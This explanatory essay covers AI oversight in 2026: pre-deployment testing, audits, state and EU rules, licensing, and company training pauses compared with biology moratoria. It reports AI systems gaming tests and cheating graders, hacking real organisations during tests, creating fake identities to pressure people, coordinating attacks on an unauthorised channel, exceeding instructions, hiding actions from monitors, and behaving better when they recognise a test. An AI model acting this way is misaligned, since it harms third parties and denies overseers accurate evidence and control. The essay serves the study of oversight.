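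Refusing to publish a study can still discourage other teams from breaking the rules, because researchers who need publications will avoid methods that could make a year's work unpublishable. This works best if the rules are clear in advance and reviewers apply them consistently, which NeurIPS's reviewers did not do in 2021. Refusal also withholds results that other people may need. A study of how chatbots manipulate voters could help a government or a platform defend against them, even if the researchers should have obtained consent and didn't. A conference could instead publish such a study with a clear account of what the researchers did wrong, though this would let them benefit from breaking the rules.

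This kind of review doesn't cover research that companies never submit. A company that runs an experiment to improve its product can use the results without writing a paper, and often has good commercial reasons to keep them secret. It can also decide which of its employees' papers outsiders see, as Google tried to do in a dispute with its ethics researchers in 2020. The public learned about Facebook's experiment because Facebook published it. A rival that ran the same test without publishing it would have avoided both criticism and review, so stricter conference rules could give companies another reason not to publish.

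To cover research that may never be published, a company would need a review that starts whether or not anyone plans a paper, for example when a team requests a large amount of computing power or wants to test a system on users. Microsoft Research has had an ethics review program since 2013, and Bernstein and colleagues credit it with considering how research affects communities and societies as well as individuals. The program can examine work that is never submitted to a conference, but Microsoft runs the program itself.

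## Outside tests, audits and the laws behind them

Outsiders have their best chance to examine a frontier model just before its release, because a company can hide an experiment but not a product it wants to sell. Governments and private groups now regularly do this pre-deployment testing. It can reveal a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, but most testers cannot stop a release themselves.

### What testers do and need

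Testers who look for dangerous abilities usually set the model a task and count how often it succeeds. Anthropic's account of its own cybersecurity tests, for example, describes capture-the-flag challenges, in which testers hide a secret on another machine and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. They repeat the task because a model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If it succeeds often, a criminal could probably use it for real break-ins.

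Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to learn what it can do, because the safeguards in the version meant for the public often make it refuse such tasks. A refusal shows that the safeguards held against one request, but another user may find a wording that gets past them, and a thief who copied the model could remove them. Testers also need the public version to learn whether the safeguards hold.

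METR, a nonprofit group that evaluates AI models, had fairly generous access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual safeguards. It also supplied the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. Evaluators can use the raw reasoning to see how the model reached an answer that looks correct.

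### Government testing in the United States

The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release, including in classified settings. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI had also updated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

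Few company ethics boards ever had such access. But CAISI can do little with a bad result except report it. The agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether to make any. The 40 evaluations don't show that any developer changed or delayed a release.

A month later President Donald Trump ordered several agencies to design a voluntary testing framework within 60 days. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance.

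The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. While the government reviews a model, the developer must store it securely, limit which employees can use it and log who does.

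Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. This makes the results more accurate, because later training cannot make them out of date, but the government then sees a model when its developer has the least time to change it. The maximum of thirty days may be enough to repair a safeguard but probably not to retrain the model.

The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Testing before release arguably matters most for these, because the developer cannot recall them. But the most advanced models are mostly closed, so this gap may matter less at first.

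The government can act more forcefully under other laws. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market. It then worked with the company on their security before making them available, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). This constrained Anthropic far more than any voluntary test could. But export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to a model that endangers people at home.

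### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and note that several other national institutes use its testing software. But AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

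This became a problem in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The White House then asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request concerned models the companies had launched on 22 September. An American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies".

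AISI regained access after 17 days, but those were among the days when a test could have been most useful. Neither bad tests nor a developer's dislike of its findings had caused the loss of access. A tester that relies on goodwill needs it from the developer's government as well as the developer, and the government may refuse for quite different reasons.

AISI can at least warn ministers who could change the law. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, quoted a letter from the institute to a parliamentary committee. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI wrote that safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham wants a 2027 G20 agreement to include independent verification of AI development among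 its principles. That could eventually give testers stronger rights, but it would not help with models released before then.

### What METR found

METR tried to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol performed on a set of software tasks, but the model cheated too often for METR to get a clear result. It exploited bugs in the tests or used methods that the task did not allow. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The score therefore depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Counting them as successes would overstate the model's ability, while counting them as failures might hide what it could do without cheating.

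This finding is useful to customers, who now know to check work the model reports as finished. METR also cautioned that the wording of its instructions could affect how often a model cheats. METR had no authority to delay the launch, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, about two weeks after METR published its summary.

In a review published in November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. The evidence for the improvement included a test in which the model had to speed up the training of a small language model. It also included a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic, so METR partly relied on what the company told it.

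The companies also had some control over what METR published. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the GPT-5.6 summary. Anthropic could edit the text about Mythos 5.2, although METR signed off on the final version. Anthropic did not pay for that review, but METR acknowledges that the companies it assesses have given it access and free use of their models. This gives METR a reason not to offend them.

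METR has nevertheless criticised a developer publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. In another project, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more internal information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluators had received, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But the companies agreed to this voluntarily and could offer worse terms next time.

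### How many runs it takes to find a rare fault

Even an independent tester with full access can miss a rare fault. If a fault appears on average once in 1,000 runs, each run has a 0.999 chance of being free of it. The chance that 500 runs are all free of it is 0.999^500, or about 61 percent, which leaves the tester about a 39 percent chance of finding it. With 3,000 runs, the chance of finding it is about 95 percent.

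If a fault appears with probability p in each run, a tester who does n runs will find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it, the tester needs about 3/p runs, or about three million for a fault that appears once in a million runs. But customers run a popular model far more often than any tester can. If they run it a million times a day, even a fault that appears only once in 1,000 runs, if testers missed it, will appear about 1,000 times a day.

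The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of showing the fault and that one run does not affect another. It also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the testers recognise the fault when they see it.

Anthropic's records show how these assumptions can fail. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. That is about one run in 23,500, so 3,000 runs would have had only a 12 percent chance of including one. But four of the six runs hit the same organisation, and Anthropic treated them as a single incident, according to Willison (2026). Counting incidents gives a rate of about one per 47,000 runs. At that rate, it would take roughly 141,000 runs to have a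 95 percent chance of including one.

Neither figure measures how often Claude would break into a system in ordinary use. The break-ins happened because a tester had mistakenly connected Claude to the internet, so they would be much more common in tests with that mistake and almost impossible in properly isolated ones. The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic apparently did not recognise it until July. More test runs would not have helped if nobody was reading the logs.

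A model that behaves better when it recognises a test causes a more serious problem. Suppose a model has a fault that appears once in 1,000 ordinary runs, but it recognises nine tests in ten and never shows the fault in those. The fault will then appear in only one test run in 10,000, and testers who do 3,000 runs will have about a 26 percent chance of finding it, instead of 95 percent. If the model recognises every test, they will never find the fault, however many runs they do. Testers can make their tests look more like ordinary work or examine records of real use, but they cannot calculate a correction for behaviour they have never seen.

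GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is a different problem, but it also makes test results hard to interpret. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

The arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because good testers look for the conditions most likely to trigger the fault instead of choosing prompts at random. If they find a prompt that raises the fault's rate from one in 1,000 to one in 20, they have about a 95 percent chance of seeing it within 60 runs. A small team with good access and a few clever attacks may therefore learn more than a large one that repeats a standard test.

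### Tests that cause harm

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test by exploiting a vulnerability in that company's system. Irregular, an independent testing company that Meta used, had misconfigured the test and given the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta's chief executive asking how the company contained its models, detected unusual behaviour and authorised tests with weaker safeguards (Blunt Rochester (2026)).

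Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. In one test, Irregular gave the fictional target a name that matched the domain of a real website, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). A mistake by one tester can affect every developer that hires it. Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests. Anthropic later searched a much larger set of records, found four incidents in all, and traced every one to tests built by the same partner (Anthropic).

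The developers share the blame, because even if an outside tester sets up a test badly, the developer supplies the model without safeguards and knows what it may be capable of. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Fortune that she was surprised the developers had not monitored the models in real time (Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*).

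The government tester AISI also had an accident. It deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on live websites and services, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reported that the model created fake identities to press people into approving malicious changes to an open-source software project. Correct settings would not have prevented this, because AISI meant the model to have access.

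These accidents are a reason to review the tests, because the people whose systems the models attacked were never asked to take part in an experiment. They are not a good reason to stop testing, since a dangerous model would reach the internet anyway once customers had it. Before a dangerous test starts, someone outside the testing team should check that the model is isolated, and someone with the authority to switch it off should watch it during the test.

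### What the rules require

The table lists the main rules from weakest to strongest. Details of the state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rule | Start | Main duties | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | September 2026 | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audits and oversight by directors | None |
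| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission can restrict access to the EU market |

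Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. Under the accord, an independent auditor or evaluator then checks the controls again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

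Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company that ignored it would pay no fine, though it would break a public promise to a president. That may deter a company that depends on government contracts or goodwill. But news of a failed audit would go to the company's directors, who could keep it private.

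The state laws are stronger because they impose duties that a company can violate. They help reviewers mainly by making companies produce dated documents. Once a developer has published its safety framework, outsiders can compare what it promised with what it did. Deadlines for reporting incidents also make it harder for a developer to keep quiet about an accident for months. But a company that publishes a weak framework and follows it may be within the law.

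The fines are small for the companies they apply to. Under New York's RAISE Act, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, and the duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fine is therefore less than 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue, and at most 0.002 percent for a company with $50 billion in revenue. A covered company would probably worry more about a rival or a journalist learning of the violation than about the fine.

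Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An audit can show that a developer never put in place a safeguard it promised, which a published framework alone cannot show. But a yearly audit will often come after a model's release, and by 2028 developers will have released many more models.

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including with deliberate attacks, and to assess and reduce risks that could affect the whole Union. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to inspect models and restrict their access to the European market.

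The EU is therefore the only authority in the table that can stop a model. But the Commission, like OpenAI's safety committee, has only a veto, and a developer does not need its approval before release. A developer could also obey a restriction in Europe and sell the same model elsewhere.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models. This would make it easier to stop a model that has gone wrong, but it would not require testing before release. Anthropic has proposed a stronger law that comes close to licensing.

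### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company it audits can replace it next year. This problem is worse in a small field, where losing one large developer may deprive an auditor of much of its income. Irregular worked for at least three of the companies that signed the accord, and METR has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

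More auditors would make it easier to replace a bad one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set the requirements for testing companies and that Britain's national accreditation service certify those that meet them. Certification could exclude incompetent testers, but the rest would still have an incentive to please their clients. More competition might strengthen that incentive, because a developer could choose the least demanding certified auditor.

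A regulator could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors to companies and paying the auditors from a fee shared by all developers. A less drastic option is to let the company propose an auditor but require the regulator's consent, as in Meta's legal settlement over housing ads. In either case the auditor, like an advisory board, should have the right to publish its conclusions.

### Licensing and its critics

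In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues for binding rules by comparing AI with aircraft. Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. It could run the tests itself, or authorise private companies to run them and inspect those companies.

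Amodei had previously supported only transparency laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois. He argues for going further because the risks have become definite enough to test for. Earlier rules might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He also concedes that regulators often know too little to regulate a complicated industry well, and that a technology's effects may become clear only when it is too late to control them.

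Cost is the most familiar objection to licensing. A hypothetical $5 million set of tests would take 0.01 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 10 percent for one that earns $50 million. Amodei's company would be among those best able to pay, so he has a financial interest in such a rule as well as an argument for it. A threshold based on computing power would spare most small developers, at least until they could build dangerous models with less computing power.

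Secrecy can add to the advantage of large companies. Smaller developers told Fortune (2026) that the White House framework might entrench closed models by giving them a reputation as "government-approved". Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups on both left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A nonprofit sued for the documents, but the administration declined to release key ones despite an agreement it had made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without access to the framework, companies cannot prepare for its tests and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply them fairly.

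Some secrecy is justified, because a published test for cyberattacks might help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. But the government could publish who must submit a model, how long the review lasts, what counts as a failure and how to appeal, while keeping the questions secret, much as schools do with exams. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to trust institutions' assurances that AI is safe without verifiable evidence.

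Political misuse is the most serious objection. An official who can block a model for safety reasons can also block it to punish its maker, or demand that it give more flattering answers about the government. The risk is plausible in the United States. Axios reported that CAISI's previous director, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out after four days, and Basu described Amodei as a bogeyman for Trump's supporters. If officials refused a licence for one of Anthropic's models, many people would suspect a political motive even if the tests were sound.

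Supporters of licensing can reply that the government already has this kind of power and uses it with few safeguards. Without a licensing law, it took two of Anthropic's models off the market through export controls and got Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold models from Britain. A law could narrow that power by listing the risks that justify a refusal, requiring written reasons and letting companies appeal to a court. Amodei proposes limiting the power to his four risks and adding protections against favouritism. This is a good reply as long as the new law replaces the informal powers. If it only adds to them, officials will have another way to pressure companies.

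The protections can also make the power to block a model useless. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under that draft, the government could block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This standard would make it hard to block a model for political reasons, but also hard to block one that is a real danger. A tester who sees a fault once in 3,000 runs can show that the fault exists, but not that a catastrophe is imminent. A lower standard, such as a serious risk that the developer has not shown it can control, would put more of the burden of proof on the company, which knows the most about the model. A short deadline for the court's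 decision would limit the harm if the government turned out to be wrong.

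## Pauses in development and who decided them

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own training twice in the second half of 2026, apparently without an order from any court or regulator. Such pauses are self-restraint unless outsiders were involved in the decision. Biologists had paused their own research decades earlier, and over time people further from the laboratory came to make those decisions.

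### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 a colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, writing as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to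 appoint an advisory committee.

The signatories were not independent of the research. Berg had planned one of the experiments himself, and Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had developed the main method for such experiments. The signatories could not punish a laboratory that went ahead, but there is no well-known case of one going ahead.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Seven months after the moratorium began, they agreed to end it for most experiments, as long as researchers matched their precautions to the risk. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. The scientists still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines with the help of its new advisory committee, and an institution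 that broke them could lose its NIH money. The committee, whose early members were mostly scientists, could only advise, but NIH could impose that advice on everyone it funded.

People with no stake in the research imposed a local pause soon afterwards. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT, and later extended it. The council appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to hear scientists on both sides. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the work go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than NIH required, and the council made those safeguards law the next month. This independent review affected both the length of the pause and the rules that followed. It also suggests that lay reviewers can handle a technical subject if they have several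 months and can question experts who disagree.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how it might become more dangerous. By 2011 two teams had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 the researchers themselves declared a 60-day pause, which ended up lasting about a year. In 2014 the CDC may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a building on the NIH campus.

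On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that the government would stop funding new studies likely to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. It asked researchers who already had money for such work to stop voluntarily. According to The New York Times, the pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later made exceptions for ten of them.

The government promised to end the pause once it adopted a new policy. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, delivered its recommendations in May 2016. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after three years and two months, when its parent department introduced an extra review of the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them. Outside experts influenced the conditions for restarting, but officials decided when the pause began and ended.

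The biology pauses held partly because few laboratories could do the experiments. Most of their scientists knew one another, and anyone who broke the 1974 moratorium would probably have had trouble publishing the results. NIH also paid for much of the American work, so one funder could reach most of the relevant laboratories. Researchers knew what would end each pause, if not always when, which made waiting easier to accept. But neither NIH's guidelines nor the 2014 pause bound a company that spent its own money.

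AI companies spend their investors' money, and no single funder can tell all of them to stop. A biologist who waited a few months might lose credit for a discovery, but an AI company may lose customers worth billions of dollars by waiting.

### The open letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the laboratories to use that time to develop shared safety rules with independent experts, who would then audit compliance. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

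No laboratory is known to have paused development in response to the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched a new AI company, xAI, in July.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The objection is reasonable, though Amodei ran one of the companies the signatories wanted to stop. It does not apply to everything they asked for,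 since companies could have agreed on outside audits while their models were still weak.

The letter also lacked anything like NIH's power over money. Its signatories could attract attention, but they had no way to make refusal costly.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic decided their own pauses, which were shorter than most of the biology pauses and covered only part of the companies' work.

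| Pause | What stopped | How long | Condition for restarting | Outsiders' known part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger safeguards, as judged by OpenAI | Investigated the incident behind it |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | No public condition known | Ran a test that produced one of the incidents behind it |
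| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | At least six days | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | No known part in the decision |
| Anthropic, from November | First stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | No known part in the decision |

OpenAI's first pause followed an attack in which its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the attack in July 2026. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they coordinated the attack for several days on an unauthorised message board. Amodei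 wrote that they also attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded them.

The agents' training may have encouraged this. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, so it may learn to cheat if cheating earns more than doing the task. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in after the attack, concluded that the agents were seeking a better score rather than following a longer-term scheme, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

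OpenAI then found that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the attack. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both events as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and used the time to test and strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Altman was describing the pause by July 30, so it probably began that month.

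Some work stayed on hold after those two weeks. OpenAI postponed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it looked for more evidence from smaller ones. Many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity had to wait until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

There is no public evidence that an independent reviewer asked for this pause, although OpenAI's safety committee has the power to halt a release. On 26 August, after OpenAI had disclosed the pause, METR published the investigation by two of its staff and a Redwood contractor. The White House also knew about the delay to Astra, but an official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

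OpenAI's own written rules are more likely to have had some influence. According to Axios, the company's safety framework required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI had adopted that requirement years before it knew what Astra could do, so it did not write the rule to justify this delay. But OpenAI also decided whether Astra met the threshold for applying it.

The second pause came a few weeks later. On 25 September OpenAI said it was reviewing cases in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case the agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, although they gathered only public information. Hours later the company said it had paused training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI later said, more specifically,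 that it had paused training because one of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

OpenAI tested its new defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of them, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, but the company did not announce this until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, anyone relying on OpenAI's September statement could have thought the pause was still in force.

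OpenAI could have asked outsiders to check the new defences before it restarted. METR and Redwood had reviewed its internal system in a pilot earlier in the year and found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

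### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic disclosed its first pause around the start of September. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including the British government test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on live websites. The British tester therefore helped produce the evidence behind the pause, but it had no power to order one. Anthropic then asked METR to review the incidents, as OpenAI had done.

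Some people in the industry instead credited *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Eventually 1,386 employees signed it. Nolan reports that the early signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that both companies endorsed the statement within hours. It may have made a pause easier to announce, but the hacks are a simpler explanation. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI's first pause.

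Anthropic's second pause, which did not follow an incident, delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and wrote that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model before starting. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*.

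The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei announced the delay. He credited no outside body there and described the delay as a decision Anthropic made on its own initiative. Outside evaluators may still have influenced the new standard, because they had already begun working inside the company.

One reader of that post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The best evidence would be Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision. If it shows that pretraining was due to start in mid-November, the company gave up pretraining time it had planned to use.

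Embedded evaluators could check such a schedule. In September Amodei promised to give outsiders such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. These evaluators would report incidents and verify that the company kept its safety commitments. Their access would make a pause much easier to verify, but verifying a pause would give them less power than deciding when it ends.

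### What a six-week delay postpones

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's 42-day delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of its length. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains that the estimate assumes research and development continue during the delay and is probably slightly too low.

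That assumption is probably much of the reason the effect is small. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in November and December with the models they already have. When pretraining begins in January, they can use what they have learned, so the new model may be better than one started in November.

Rules that apply to every new model have a larger effect than a single delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Lifland predicts that if this continued the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

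Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project expects this to delay the same two milestones, the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. It generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The estimated delay is 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. The effect is this small because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both estimates come from one model, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

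Anthropic mainly wanted to use its six weeks to improve security and alignment, which none of these figures measures. The pause may have been worthwhile if the company makes its model much harder to steal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. Postponing those capabilities for much longer might not help if the company achieves nothing with the time.

### The rivalry argument

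Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. In February 2026 it weakened that promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. According to Axios, the company argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on without strong ones.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrated the argument with rough numbers. In the example, AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if a careful company develops it first and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. If the careful company has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70 percent. If it stops alone, the rival develops AI first and the chance falls to 60 percent, so stopping is the worse choice.

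The conclusion can change if competition makes the rival less careful. For example, if the rival would slow down without the careful company close behind, and so raise its own chance of success to 75 percent, stopping would be better than continuing. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the whole field, although he thinks a leading company can also encourage others to adopt safer practices.

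The argument therefore depends on how much safer a company is than its rivals and how much its own progress speeds them up. Each company has a reason to answer both questions in its own favour. Independent reviewers may not know the answers either, but they could ask for evidence and would have less to gain from continuing development.

Anthropic's revised promise is also weaker because outsiders can't tell as easily when the company must stop. Unlike an unconditional promise, it depends on what rivals are doing, which is open to dispute, especially when those rivals keep their training secret. And Anthropic was able to weaken the original promise before it ever had to keep it.

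The pauses of 2026 show that a company can accept losing a few weeks despite rivalry. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. No company has tried a year-long pause, which would be much harder to accept.

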